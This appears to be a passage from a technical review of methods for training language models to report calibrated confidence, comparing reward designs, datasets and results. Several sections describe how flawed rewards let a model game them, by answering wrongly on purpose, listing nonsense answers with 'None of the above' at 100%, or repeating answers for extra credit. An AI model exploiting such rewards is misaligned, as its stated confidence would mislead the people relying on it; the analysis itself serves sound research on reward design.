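| Training reward | Written analysis | HotpotQA ECE | Other datasets, ECE | Average tokens on HotpotQA |
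|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | No | 0.37 | 0.46 | 92 |
| Correctness | Yes | 0.34 | 0.39 | 224 |
| RLCR | No | 0.09 | 0.26 | 113 |
| RLCR | Yes | 0.03 | 0.21 | 249 |

Most of the improvement comes from the reward. Asking a model to reflect on its uncertainty helps a little, but more than doubles the length of the response. However, the comparison removes the analysis only at test time. The model in the third row had practised writing analyses throughout training, so its results don't show how well RLCR would work if the model had never written any.

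### Keeping the confidence reward away from the answer

A Brier or log penalty can give a model an incentive to answer wrongly on purpose. One way to remove this incentive is to apply the penalty only to the confidence. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) did this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct on trivia questions. The model first writes an answer, which becomes part of the prompt. It then states a confidence from 0 to 10, and the log score of that confidence is the whole reward. Clipping the confidence slightly away from 0 and 1 avoids infinite penalties. Because the updates apply only to the confidence tokens, training can't reinforce deliberate errors. It also gives the model no incentive to improve its answers, so a developer who wants better accuracy needs a separate training stage.

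It is unclear whether the separation also weakens the confidence training. When Damani and colleagues kept their Brier-only reward from affecting the answer on HotpotQA, the model had an ECE of 0.08 and an AUROC of 0.53, ranking answers much worse than RLCR. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, reran Rewarding Doubt on Qwen3-8B and found it about as good as RLCR at ranking. Rewarding Doubt's ECE was slightly higher than RLCR's on mathematics (0.169 against 0.145) and clearly lower on eight non-mathematical datasets (0.240 against 0.312).

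Ma and colleagues train answer and confidence in a single run but reward them separately. The reasoning and answer are rewarded for correctness, and the confidence is penalized by its distance from a target. The target is a weighted average of whether this response was right (1 or 0) and the share of all responses to the question that were right. If the weights are equal and five of eight responses are right, the share is 0.625, so the target is about 0.81 for a right response and 0.31 for a wrong one. Including the group's share makes the target less noisy than using only 0 or 1.

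The distance is an absolute difference, which is not a proper score. If the model can't tell its right responses from its wrong ones, it gets the highest expected reward by reporting the median target, here 81%, even though its chance of being right is about 63%. Ma and colleagues prove that their method leads to honest confidence, but their proof assumes a strictly proper scoring rule, so it doesn't cover this reward.

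On five mathematics benchmarks, their Qwen3-8B reached 60.8% accuracy with an ECE of 0.128, compared with 56.5% and 0.139 for RLCR, so nearly all of the advantage is in accuracy. When they gave the whole response a joint reward instead, accuracy fell to 57.3% and ECE rose to 0.258.

### The cost in accuracy

Ma and colleagues explain this advantage by pointing to a conflict between accuracy and calibration. They argue that an overconfident model's more confident responses are also right more often than its less confident ones, so an update that lowers average confidence will make right responses less likely. But they treat the model's accuracy as fixed when they derive how to improve calibration, and making right answers more common also narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy.

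The argument applies especially poorly to RLCR. At 95% confidence, RLCR's Brier penalty subtracts 0.0025 from the reward for a right answer and 0.90 from the reward for a wrong one, so it strengthens an overconfident model's incentive to be right. The penalty weakens that incentive only when confidence is below 50%.

The measured downside varies from study to study. *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) compared RLCR with the correctness reward, as did Wang and colleagues.

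| Study | Model and questions | Accuracy, correctness reward | Accuracy, RLCR | ECE, correctness reward | ECE, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Ma and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 57.4% | 56.5% | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 56.9% | 54.8% | 0.40 | 0.22 |
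| Lee and Lee | Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 66.6% | 66.0% | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Lee and Lee | Llama-8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, mathematics | 59.5% | 52.1% | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 64.2% | 65.3% | 0.32 | 0.14 |

Only the Llama model lost much accuracy, and it also gained the least calibration. Ma and colleagues' model trained with the correctness reward scored 60.4% when they took its confidence from token probabilities, and 57.4% when they had it state a confidence. RLCR seems to lose about four points compared with the higher figure, but the correctness-trained model also lost three points when it stated a confidence, although it had never trained on confidence. When Wang and colleagues reran the decoupled method, its accuracy was 64.7%, slightly below RLCR's. Training for calibration may reduce accuracy slightly, but the evidence for a general trade-off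 is weak.

### A narrow range of confidence

Wang and colleagues identify a more basic obstacle. A model learns only from the responses it produces, and before training it hardly ever states a low confidence. When they sampled ten answers per question from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B, each model stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of its responses, even though many answers were wrong.

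Suppose a model has a 40% chance of being right, but it writes "95%" in 99 out of 100 responses and "40%" in the other. With eight responses per question, 92% of groups contain no "40%" response, so training cannot reinforce it in those groups. On average, the pull towards "40%" is proportional to how often the model already writes it. Here, the pull is about 25 times weaker than if the model wrote both numbers equally often.

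In a run with Qwen3-8B, ECE fell during RLCR training but AUROC did not rise, because the model moved its confidence among a few frequently used values instead of spreading it out. Accuracy was 39.1% lower on the hard MinervaMath problems than on the easier MATH-500, but average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised training before the reinforcement learning. They sample 50 responses to each question and give each response a target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on the question and the response's own score, which is 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. They choose equal numbers of responses for each target value, so that low and medium confidences are as common as high ones. The model learns the confidence from all the chosen responses but the reasoning only from the correct ones, to avoid imitating mistakes.

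| Qwen3-8B, trained with | Mathematics, ECE | AUROC | Other datasets, ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 0.145 | 0.82 | 0.312 | 0.69 |
| CalibSFT | 0.142 | 0.80 | 0.255 | 0.61 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.086 | 0.86 | 0.182 | 0.71 |

CalibSFT also helped four other reinforcement learning methods, including Rewarding Doubt and decoupled training, and accuracy rose slightly on average. After the supervised stage alone, the model ranked answers outside mathematics less well than the original model did (0.61 against 0.66), so the stage prepares a model for reinforcement learning but does not replace it. The supervised stage also requires many extra responses.

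A supervised stage before reinforcement learning can lower accuracy on subjects it didn't cover. Damani and colleagues added one before RLCR training on mathematics, using 500 examples with analyses by DeepSeek-R1. AUROC on mathematics rose from 0.67 to 0.78, but accuracy on other subjects fell from 50.9% to 43.8%. The model often reached the right answer in its reasoning and then put an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a sentence to the prompt that told it not to do this raised accuracy to 49.8%.

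### Confidence in the reasoning as well as the answer

Lee and Lee's method, RL-ARC, asks the model for two numbers: its confidence $c_a$ that the answer is right and its confidence $c_r$ that the reasoning is sound. It starts from the RLCR reward and subtracts

$$\begin{cases}\lambda_1 (c_a-c_r)^2 & \text{if the answer is right}\\ \lambda_2\, c_r^2 & \text{if the answer is wrong}\end{cases}$$

The term for right answers is a consistency penalty in the sense used here, while the term for wrong answers penalizes confidence in reasoning that led to a mistake.

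When Qwen2.5-7B was trained on mathematics and tested on unfamiliar subjects, RL-ARC had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.16, compared with 0.20 for RLCR. Its accuracy was 47.3%, compared with 46.0% for RLCR and 47.6% for the correctness reward. Lee and Lee then tested each term separately on the same subjects.

| Terms added to RLCR | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.0% | 0.20 | 0.54 |
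| Agreement on right answers | 47.5% | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| Penalty on wrong answers | 47.1% | 0.15 | 0.53 |
| Both | 47.3% | 0.16 | 0.54 |

Rewarding agreement did not improve calibration, which makes sense because the model can earn that reward by writing the same number twice. All of the improvement in ECE came from the penalty on wrong answers. AUROC barely changed, which suggests that the model lowered its confidence on right and wrong answers alike.

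The full reward also encourages understatement. With both weights at 1 and a 50% chance of being right, the model earns the highest average reward by reporting 40% confidence in the answer and 20% in the reasoning. This bias helps correct overconfidence, but a model that fully optimized the reward would be underconfident. With only the penalty on wrong answers, the best strategy is to report zero confidence in the reasoning and honest confidence in the answer. The improvement in that row must therefore come from how the network learns, perhaps because reporting low confidence in the reasoning makes the model more likely to report low confidence in the answer.

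### Events that depend on chance

Standard GRPO has a serious flaw when models are trained to forecast events that could go either way, rather than to answer questions with fixed answers. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether switching a gene off or altering its activity would strongly affect a cell. They used the log score as the reward and real laboratory results as the outcomes. ECE fell from 0.292 to 0.036 when they stopped dividing rewards by their standard deviation. Two other reinforcement learning algorithms that don't use this division did about as well as the corrected version.

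The cause is easiest to see in an example where an event has an 80% chance of happening, half the responses in a group forecast 75%, and the other half forecast 85%. All of them are scored against the same outcome. The 85% forecast's log score is 0.13 higher than the 75% forecast's if the event happens and 0.51 lower if it doesn't. On average the two score almost exactly the same, as they should, since both are five points off.

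Dividing by the standard deviation gives the better forecast in each group an advantage of +1 and the worse one −1, however large the gap between their rewards. The higher forecast is the better one 80% of the time, so its average advantage is $0.8-0.2=0.6$, and training pushes the forecasts up. The Brier score gives the same result in this example. In a simulation with known probabilities, Bereket and Leskovec's model ended up reporting the minimum of 1% for every event with a probability below 50%, and the maximum of 99% for every other event.

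*AlphaBet* (2026) analyzes forecasts with several possible outcomes more generally and finds that, besides causing overconfidence, the division can flatten a forecast or move probability from one outcome to another. The example doesn't carry over directly to ordinary question answering, where different responses to one question can be right or wrong independently, but Damani and colleagues left the division out anyway.

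In *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter model to estimate each team's chance of winning at any point in an American football game. Scoring each forecast against the result of that game made calibration worse. They attribute this to the noise in a single result and to updates that corrupted the model's written reasoning.

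Researchers replaced each football game's result as the training target with an empirical win rate, the share of past games in a similar state that the team went on to win. They also kept the updates away from the reasoning, either by having the model forecast without reasoning or by masking the reasoning in the response. The model then matched the calibration of the betting market. Because they made both changes, the success doesn't show how much of the original failure came from noise in the game results. In theory, a Brier reward has the same optimum with either target, and the win rate only makes the signal steadier. Computing a win rate requires many comparable past cases, which are available for football but not for most political questions.

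Single outcomes can work as training signals, so the failure in football is not a general result about noisy outcomes. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a web-searching model on more than 2,100 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket, using a Brier reward and one pass through the data. Calibration improved by 30% to 40%. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compares five scoring rules as rewards for GPT-OSS-120B on news questions. Most of the resulting models beat the untrained one, with the best AUROC from training on the Brier score and the lowest ECE from training on the log score.

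### What a model learns when it learns confidence

Good calibration on test questions doesn't show what information the model uses. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, 2026) investigated this with ten open-weight models. The study used supervised training, not reinforcement learning, and took confidence from a small probe attached to the network instead of from the model's text. Before answering a multiple-choice question, the model had to predict the probability it would give to the correct option. Before training, stated confidence had almost no correlation with that probability (0.04). After training, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.73 with it on topics held out from training.

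They then compared the trained confidence with the concentration of the model's answers, defined for $M$ options as

$$1-\frac{H}{\log M}, \qquad H=-\sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i\log p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability the model gives to option $i$. Concentration is 0 if the model spreads its probability evenly and 1 if it puts everything on one option. Usually it rises and falls with accuracy, but a firmly held mistake separates them. If a model gives 97% to a wrong option and 1% to each of the other three, its concentration is 0.88 and its accuracy is 0.01.

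On arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions, the confidence of Qwen3.5-9B followed accuracy more closely than concentration (correlations of 0.99 and 0.84). On medical topics absent from the training data, it followed concentration more closely than accuracy (0.94 and 0.81), and the model was highly confident on many questions where it reliably picked the same wrong option. Across all ten models, the further a question was from the training data, the more confidence reflected concentration. The confidence of models trained on arithmetic switched to tracking concentration when the questions were about science or medicine.

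Yax and colleagues suggest that a model has access only to its own beliefs, not to the truth, so how strongly it favours an answer is its best general clue to whether the answer is correct. Near the training data, it can also learn which kinds of question it tends to get wrong. Their models answered without reasoning first, and a model that works through a problem might detect errors that these could not. Still, the finding could plausibly explain why models trained with RLCR and its successors remain overconfident on unfamiliar subjects, since learning its weaknesses in mathematics does not teach a model its weaknesses in medicine.

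### How much consistency comes for free

RLCR scores one answer and its confidence report at a time and never compares two reports. Damani and colleagues still tested whether the trained model's reports had become more consistent.

In one test, the model wrote a new analysis and confidence many times for the same fixed solution and answer. For most questions, the confidence varied little. A model that always wrote the same number would also pass, but this one used most of the range from 0 to 1. Its confidence varied more when it solved the question again from scratch, which could lead to a different answer, so the stability applies to repeated analyses of the same answer. It doesn't show that the confidence is accurate. Averaging over several analyses improved the Brier score only modestly.

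The other test, like the work of Matta and colleagues, concerned rival answers. Damani and colleagues sampled several complete responses to a question, averaged the confidence for each distinct answer and added up the averages. On HotpotQA, the sums for RLCR clustered tightly around 1. On unfamiliar datasets they exceeded 1, but by much less than the sums for the model trained with the correctness reward.

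Lower average confidence alone does not explain the HotpotQA result. If a model always reported 62%, its confidences would sum to 1.24 when it gave two different answers and 1.86 when it gave three. To keep the sum near 1, a model has to lower its confidence when it gives more different answers. But 1 is the ideal sum only if the samples include the right answer. If they miss it on a fifth of the questions, calibrated sums would average 0.8, so sums clustered around 1 may still reflect some overconfidence.

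This test also shows why consistency and calibration improved together. At most one of the distinct answers to a question is right, so if the confidence in each answer is calibrated, the confidences for a question can't sum to more than 1 on average. A higher average proves overconfidence, even when the right answers are unknown. Scoring confidence against the truth therefore also improves this kind of consistency, but only to the extent that the model becomes calibrated.

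Neither test covers negations, reworded questions or a stated distribution, so it is unknown how much RLCR improves consistency in those cases. Work by Yax and colleagues suggests that agreement between a model's confidence and how often it gives the same answer could generalize further than calibration does. On unfamiliar questions, a model with that agreement would also be confident in the mistakes it makes every time.

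## Scoring a full distribution over possible answers

The most direct way to stop a model's reports from contradicting each other is to ask for a single list of answers with a probability for each, and take the other reports from that list. In the Olympics example, the list gives St. Louis 55%, Chicago 35% and another city 10%. The point answer is the top entry, "St. Louis", and its confidence is 55%. Neither can contradict the distribution because both are part of it. The model may still give a different number when asked about St. Louis separately, and its token probability may differ too. The probabilities in the list could also be wrong or fail to form a valid distribution.

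### Invalid lists and wrong lists

Suppose 55%, 35% and 10% are the true probabilities. The table shows the multi-answer Brier score of three lists.

| List | St. Louis, Chicago, other | Sum | If St. Louis is right | If Chicago is right | If another city is right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.55, 0.35, 0.10 | 1 | 0.335 | 0.735 | 1.235 | 0.565 |
| Overconfident | 0.90, 0.10, 0 | 1 | 0.02 | 1.62 | 1.82 | 0.76 |
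| Invalid | 0.65, 0.45, 0.20 | 1.3 | 0.365 | 0.765 | 1.265 | 0.595 |

If St. Louis is right, for example, the invalid list scores $(1-0.65)^2+0.45^2+0.20^2=0.365$. It scores 0.03 worse than the honest list whichever city is right, a small penalty for probabilities that add up to 130%. The overconfident list is valid but scores 0.195 worse than the honest list on average. A developer who wants the probabilities to sum to 1 may therefore need a separate rule, but that rule will not detect overconfidence.

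### Several answers in one response

Puri, Damani and colleagues extended RLCR to lists in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*. The model reasons about several candidates together, then writes $K$ different answers with a confidence after each. If $y_i$ is 1 when answer $i$ is right and 0 otherwise, and $q_i$ is its confidence, the reward is

$$R=\sum_{i=1}^{K} y_i-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}(q_i-y_i)^2$$

With one answer, this reward is the same as the RLCR reward. A list that repeats an answer receives no reward. On questions with only one right answer, a list whose confidences sum to more than 1 also loses a separate reward for following the required format.

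The paper cites the proof for single-answer RLCR and gives none for lists, but the argument extends easily. If the model honestly reports an answer's probability $p$ of being right, that answer adds $p-p(1-p)/K$ to the expected reward. This increases with $p$, so the best list contains the $K$ most likely answers with honest confidences. If only one answer can be right, those confidences never sum to more than 1, so the format rule doesn't penalize honesty. The incentive to improve on hard questions is also stronger than in single-answer RLCR. With three answers, raising one answer's chance of being right from 5% to 10% adds 0.036 to the expected reward, compared with 0.0075 for a single answer.

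Puri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to give three answers per question on three tasks. DDXPlus is a diagnosis task in which several answers may be right. HotpotQA-Modified has one right answer per question, but some of the paragraphs needed to find it are missing. MBPP consists of short programming problems. For comparison, the researchers ran a single-answer RLCR model three times on each question.

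| Task | Method | Right answers per three | Accuracy of top answer | ECE of top answer | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDXPlus | Single-answer, three runs | 0.65 | 55% | 0.02 | 1,378 |
| DDXPlus | Multi-answer | 0.77 | 43% | 0.01 | 510 |
| HotpotQA-Modified | Single-answer, three runs | 0.22 | 17% | 0.13 | 1,782 |
| HotpotQA-Modified | Multi-answer | 0.27 | 19% | 0.31 | 622 |
| MBPP | Single-answer, three runs | 0.89 | 27% | 0.53 | 518 |
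| MBPP | Multi-answer | 1.38 | 48% | 0.37 | 251 |

The lists contained more right answers and used between a third and a half of the tokens. Prompting the single-answer model for a list did not have the same effect. On DDXPlus, its lists had only 0.49 right answers on average. But the multi-answer model's first diagnosis was right much less often, perhaps partly because the reward gives the same credit for a right answer anywhere in the list.

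The ECE of 0.01 on DDXPlus also looks better than it is, because the confidences match average accuracy but hardly distinguish right diagnoses from wrong ones. The top answer's Brier score was 0.24, and a model with the same accuracy that always reported 43% confidence would score 0.245.

On HotpotQA-Modified, fewer than 30% of the lists contained the right answer, so honest confidences would usually have summed to much less than 1. The format allows such totals and the reward favours them, but the model strongly tended to make its confidences sum to 1. Puri and colleagues report that exploration during training did not overcome this tendency.

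### Giving the remaining probability a name

Wang, Ma and Liu (2025), in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*, get around this habit by adding an entry called "None of the above". On open-ended questions, the prompt asks for fewer than five possible answers, including this one, with confidences that sum to 1. Multiple-choice questions don't need the extra entry because the listed options already cover every possible answer. The entry with the highest confidence becomes the final answer.

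The reward is −1 if the confidences do not sum to 1. Otherwise it is the RLCR reward for the top entry. The lowest RLCR reward is −1, given for a wrong answer at 100% confidence, so a valid list never scores below an invalid one. In the Olympics example, the average reward is 0.3025 for the honest list, 0.18 for the overconfident one and −1 for the invalid one.

The penalty depends only on the sum of the probabilities, and the rest of the reward is unaffected by anything below the top entry. A list with St. Louis at 55%, Chicago at 0% and everything else at 45% earns as much as the honest list. The lower entries improved slightly in training. For Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the multi-answer Brier score fell from 0.452 to 0.435 on MMLU-Pro and from 1.190 to 1.124 on MedXpertQA, a very hard medical exam. But spreading probability evenly over $m$ options scores $1-1/m$, which is below 1, so the trained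 model's distributions on MedXpertQA were still worse than uniform ones.

Choosing the most probable entry as the final answer can also distort the reported probabilities if "None of the above" is eligible. Suppose a model honestly gives St. Louis 30%, Chicago 15% and "None of the above" 55%. Its final answer is then "None of the above", which a grader would mark wrong if the correct answer is St. Louis. Training would push the model to understate the probability of "None of the above". Excluding that entry when choosing the answer avoids this.

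Using the same model, Wang, Ma and Liu compared three formats after reinforcement learning: one answer with a confidence, two guesses with a confidence for each, and a full distribution. They trained on MedQA for the multiple-choice tests and on HotpotQA for the open-ended ones.

| Test questions | ECE, one confidence | ECE, two guesses | ECE, distribution | AUROC, one confidence | AUROC, distribution |
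|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (familiar) | 0.091 | 0.046 | 0.038 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.174 | 0.155 | 0.052 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| MedXpertQA | 0.688 | 0.581 | 0.451 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| HotpotQA (familiar) | 0.054 | 0.045 | 0.029 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| MedCaseReasoning | 0.454 | 0.260 | 0.156 | 0.65 | 0.64 |

Accuracy differed by little more than one point between reporting a single confidence and reporting a distribution. ECE fell most on unfamiliar questions, where single-answer RLCR is weakest. On MedCaseReasoning, a set of clinical cases, reporting a distribution lowered the model's confidence without making it a better guide to which answers were right.

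Lower confidence is not always an improvement. With prompting alone, DeepSeek-V3 answered 88% of MedQA questions correctly when it gave a distribution and 89% when it gave one confidence, but its ECE was 0.096 with the distribution and 0.029 with one confidence. The distribution format also works poorly for some subjects. On the competition problems in OlympiadBench, prompting Qwen3-4B-Instruct for a distribution instead of one confidence lowered accuracy from 73.4% to 67.0%. A step-by-step calculation usually produces one result, with no obvious alternatives to list. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy to 74.0%.

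It is unclear how much of the benefit comes from considering alternatives and how much from making the confidences sum to 1. On open-ended questions, asking for confidences that need not sum to 1 and then dividing each by their total gave an ECE of 0.302, slightly better than the 0.331 from asking the model for a valid distribution, but a worse AUROC (0.64 against 0.68). In one response that Wang, Ma and Liu print, a draft of the distribution summed to 115%. The model then cut the five least likely options from 5% to 2% each and left its top answer at 60%.

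### Asking about each rival separately

That kind of adjustment can hide useful information. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, point out that a model shown all the candidates together can use simple arithmetic to make its confidence scores coherent. Their method, DINCO, uses a separate prompt for each candidate and needs no training.

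A model with no information about a person might give 60% to the claim that he was born in 1980 and 60% to the claim that he was born in 1990. The mere presence of a claim in the prompt raises the model's confidence in it, an effect Wang and Stengel-Eskin call suggestibility. In a test of Qwen3-8B on trivia questions, the total confidence across rival answers was higher on average when the model's own answer was wrong, so a high total is a sign that the answer may be wrong.

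DINCO has the model generate rivals to its answer, then divides its confidence in the answer by the total:

$$\frac{f(a)}{\max\bigl(1,\; f(a)+\sum_b w_b\,f(b)\bigr)}$$

Here $f(a)$ is the confidence in the answer, $f(b)$ is the confidence in rival $b$, and $w_b$ is a weight that corrects for overlap. In the earlier example, the model gave St. Louis 70%, Chicago 40% and any other city 10% when asked about each separately. The total is 1.2, so the adjusted confidence in St. Louis is 58%. If the total is below 1, the confidence is unchanged, because the list may lack an answer that the model considers plausible.

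The weights come from a second network that predicts which claims imply or contradict each other. If "Chicago" and "Chicago, Illinois" are both rivals, each gets about half weight. A rival compatible with the main answer gets little or no weight. On the trivia questions, division without these weights produced an ECE of 0.358, worse than the 0.240 of the unadjusted confidence. Adding the weights lowered ECE to 0.171.

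The full method averages the adjusted confidence with answer frequency, which reduced ECE further to 0.097. It used ten calls to the model per question, and answer frequency alone did not match it even with 100 runs. Asking for all the candidates and their confidences in one prompt gave an ECE of 0.341. The model in that comparison had not been trained to state distributions, so the result doesn't show whether DINCO would beat one that had.

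DINCO works less well without access to token probabilities. For GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA, its AUROC was 0.79 with them and 0.61 with text alone.

### Scoring the network's own probabilities

A developer who trains a model can also score probabilities that the model never writes out. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, do this for the confidence itself. After the model answers, they read the network's probability $q_i$ of writing each confidence from 0% to 100%, and train on the loss

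$$\sum_{i=0}^{100} q_i\left(y-\frac{i}{100}\right)^2$$

The loss is the Brier penalty averaged over every confidence the model might have written. If the answer is wrong and the model is equally likely to write 90% or 40%, the loss is $0.5\times0.81+0.5\times0.16=0.485$.

Li, Wu and colleagues prove that the expected loss is lowest when the network puts all its probability on the number closest to the true chance of being right. If that chance is 66.7%, the network should always write 67%. This is because the loss is linear in the $q_i$, so putting all the probability on some single number must be optimal, and the Brier score is best for the number nearest the true chance.

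Because the loss covers all 101 numbers, the model can learn to use a rare one without first writing it. But a confidence the model almost never uses can still be slow to learn, as it is under RLCR.

ConfTuner reduced the ECE of Llama-3.1-8B on HotpotQA from 0.480 to 0.041 after four minutes of training on 2,000 questions with four graphics cards, but accuracy fell from 36.2% to 33.2%. For Qwen2.5-7B, ECE fell only from 0.631 to 0.421. ConfTuner produces one well-founded confidence number with little compute, but that number doesn't show which other answers are plausible.

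For questions with a fixed list of options, a developer can apply a similar idea to the answers. *SanSi* trains a model with a reward of 1 or 0 for correctness, minus the network's probability for the option it chose, as *SanSi* (2026) explains. Let $p_k$ be the probability of option $k$, and let $d_k$ be 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. The average update is then

$$\sum_k (d_k-p_k)\nabla p_k=-\tfrac12\nabla\sum_k(p_k-d_k)^2$$

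so training reduces the Brier score of the whole distribution. This works because the network draws its answer from the same probabilities that the reward subtracts, and training treats each reward as a fixed number. If the model could write any confidence $c$ it liked, a reward of $y-c$ would favour writing 0% every time.

*Beyond Sharpening* (2026) applies proper scores to answer frequencies on reasoning problems. Suppose a model can't tell apart two kinds of problem. The right answer is A for the first kind, which makes up 70% of cases, and B for the second, which makes up 30%. If the model answers in those proportions, a majority vote still gives A, but some runs give B. Training can then reinforce B once the model learns to recognize the second kind of problem.

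### Unlisted and duplicate answers

Open-ended questions have no complete list of options, so some probability belongs to answers that the model doesn't mention. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) calls this remainder "unexpressed mass". Ignoring it inflates the probabilities of the listed answers. For example, if a model lists only St. Louis and Chicago and rescales their probabilities to sum to 1, an answer it gave 55% rises to 61%.

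Scoring the remainder as an answer brings back confidence reward hacking. If "None of the above" counts as right whenever the list lacks the right answer, a model can get a perfect Brier score by listing a nonsense city at 0% and "None of the above" at 100%.

A bonus of 1 for listing the right answer does not remove the incentive to give nonsense answers. If the model lists one answer with probability $p$ and honestly gives the remainder $1-p$, the multi-answer Brier score averages $2p(1-p)$. The expected reward is then $p-2p(1-p)=2p^2-p$, which is negative when $p$ is below 50%, so nonsense earns a higher reward. Halving the weight of the Brier score makes the expected reward $p^2$, the same as in RLCR, and removes the incentive.

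Duplicates cause the opposite problem by giving one answer too much credit. Without a rule against repetition, a model that is 55% sure of St. Louis could list it three times for an expected 1.65 correctness points, while three different cities could earn at most 1. To prevent this, *Vector Policy Optimization* (2026) replaces repeated answers with zeros during training.

Such rules easily catch exact copies, but not different wordings of the same answer. If a model gives "St. Louis" 30%, "Saint Louis" 25%, "Chicago" 35% and another city 10%, the list is valid and its top entry is Chicago, although the model gives St. Louis 55% in total. The same problem occurs with code, where Puri and colleagues count two programs as different if their syntax differs. In their example of diverse output, two of the three programs convert both numbers to text and compare the lengths, with the steps arranged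 slightly differently.

The usual remedy is to group answers by meaning before scoring them, as *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026) does. But *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) warns that grouping can introduce errors. If a grader accepts both "St. Louis" and "Saint Louis" as correct but wrongly treats them as different answers, the reward would credit the model twice for the same knowledge.

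## Penalizing disagreement between two reports of the same belief

A stated distribution keeps a model's answer and confidence in agreement, but reports that the model gives separately, such as verbal confidence and token probability, can still contradict each other. A developer can subtract a penalty for this disagreement from the reward. The result depends on whether training also scores the reports against the truth and whether the two reports should agree.

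### The general reward

Let $y$ be 1 if an event happens and 0 if it does not, and let $a$ and $b$ be two reports of its probability. The general reward is

$$R = -S(a,y) - S(b,y) - \lambda\, d(a,b)$$

where $S$ is a proper scoring rule written as a loss, $d$ is a distance that is zero when the reports agree, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. As with the coherence penalties discussed earlier, honesty stays optimal whenever the honest reports have zero distance, because no other pair of reports then does better on any of the three terms.

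With the Brier score and a squared distance, three cases cover most methods in use. The event has probability $p$, and the table leaves out constants.

| What training scores | Expected loss | Best reports |
|---|---|---|
| Both reports against labels, plus the gap | $(a-p)^2+(b-p)^2+\lambda(a-b)^2$ | $a=b=p$ for every $\lambda$ |
| Only the gap | $\lambda(a-b)^2$ | Any $a=b$ |
| $a$ against labels, plus the gap, with $b$ stuck | $(a-p)^2+\lambda(a-b)^2$ | $a=\dfrac{p+\lambda b}{1+\lambda}$ |

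When both reports are scored against labels with a proper scoring rule, the penalty is redundant at the optimum, because a model already maximizes its expected score by reporting its actual belief both times. Without labels, the reward depends only on whether the reports agree, so two reports of 5% earn as much as two reports of 60%, whatever the truth.

The last row is the dangerous case because the penalty can make an accurate report wrong. Suppose $p$ is 0.6, $b$ is stuck at 0.9 and $\lambda$ is 1. The best value of $a$ is then $(0.6+0.9)/2=0.75$, so the penalty halves the disagreement by adding an error of 15 percentage points to an otherwise correct report. With $\lambda=0.1$ the best $a$ is 0.63, and with $\lambda=10$ it is 0.87. An absolute distance is worse here. With a weight of 1, the penalty falls faster than the expected Brier score rises all the way from 0.6 to 0.9, so the best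 $a$ is 0.9.

If $b$ can move, the same loss is minimized at $a=b=p$, so the penalty makes the unlabelled report as accurate as the labelled one. Whether a penalty spreads accuracy or error therefore depends on which report changes more. A report may change only slowly in the network, or the developer may have fixed it as a target for the other.

### Reports that should differ

The guarantee requires honest reports to have zero distance, and some pairs of reports fail this condition. A token probability, for instance, is the probability of a particular string of words. In an example from *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (2020), changing the wording of a correct answer from "devoted" to "dedicated" raised its probability from 0.04 to 0.94. The same problem affects yes-or-no questions. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024) denies that a model's confidence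 in a claim is the probability it gives to the word "Yes", because other words also express agreement. Adding up the probabilities of all the equivalent answers gives the probability that the model will express the claim, which need not be the probability that the claim is true.

Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, explain the difference with a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. A model that imitates text should say "heads" as often as people write it, which may not be 60% of the time. A model that predicts the next toss should say "heads" every time, because this gives the most correct predictions. Only a model asked for the probability should answer 60%.

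This is why training with the correctness reward concentrates answers. In the earlier example with 60/40 odds, the ideal model gives the likelier answer every time but states a confidence of 60%. The 40-point gap between how often it gives that answer and its stated confidence is not a fault.

A consistency penalty would damage this model. Let $f$ be the frequency of the likelier answer and $c$ the stated confidence in it. With a correctness reward, a Brier penalty on $c$ and a squared gap with weight 1, the expected reward is, up to a constant,

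$$0.4+0.2f-(c-0.6)^2-(c-f)^2$$

which is highest at $f=0.8$ and $c=0.7$. The model now gives the likelier answer less often, so its accuracy falls from 60% to 56%, and it overstates its confidence by ten points. Labels do not prevent this, because the penalty compares two quantities that an honest and accurate model would keep apart.

Wagner and Abend call it a "category error" to treat such gaps as failures of calibration. This seems right for an ideal model. But real models fall short of the ideal, and how often they repeat an answer is often good evidence of whether it is correct. Answer frequency can therefore help estimate a model's confidence, even where it doesn't define that confidence well.

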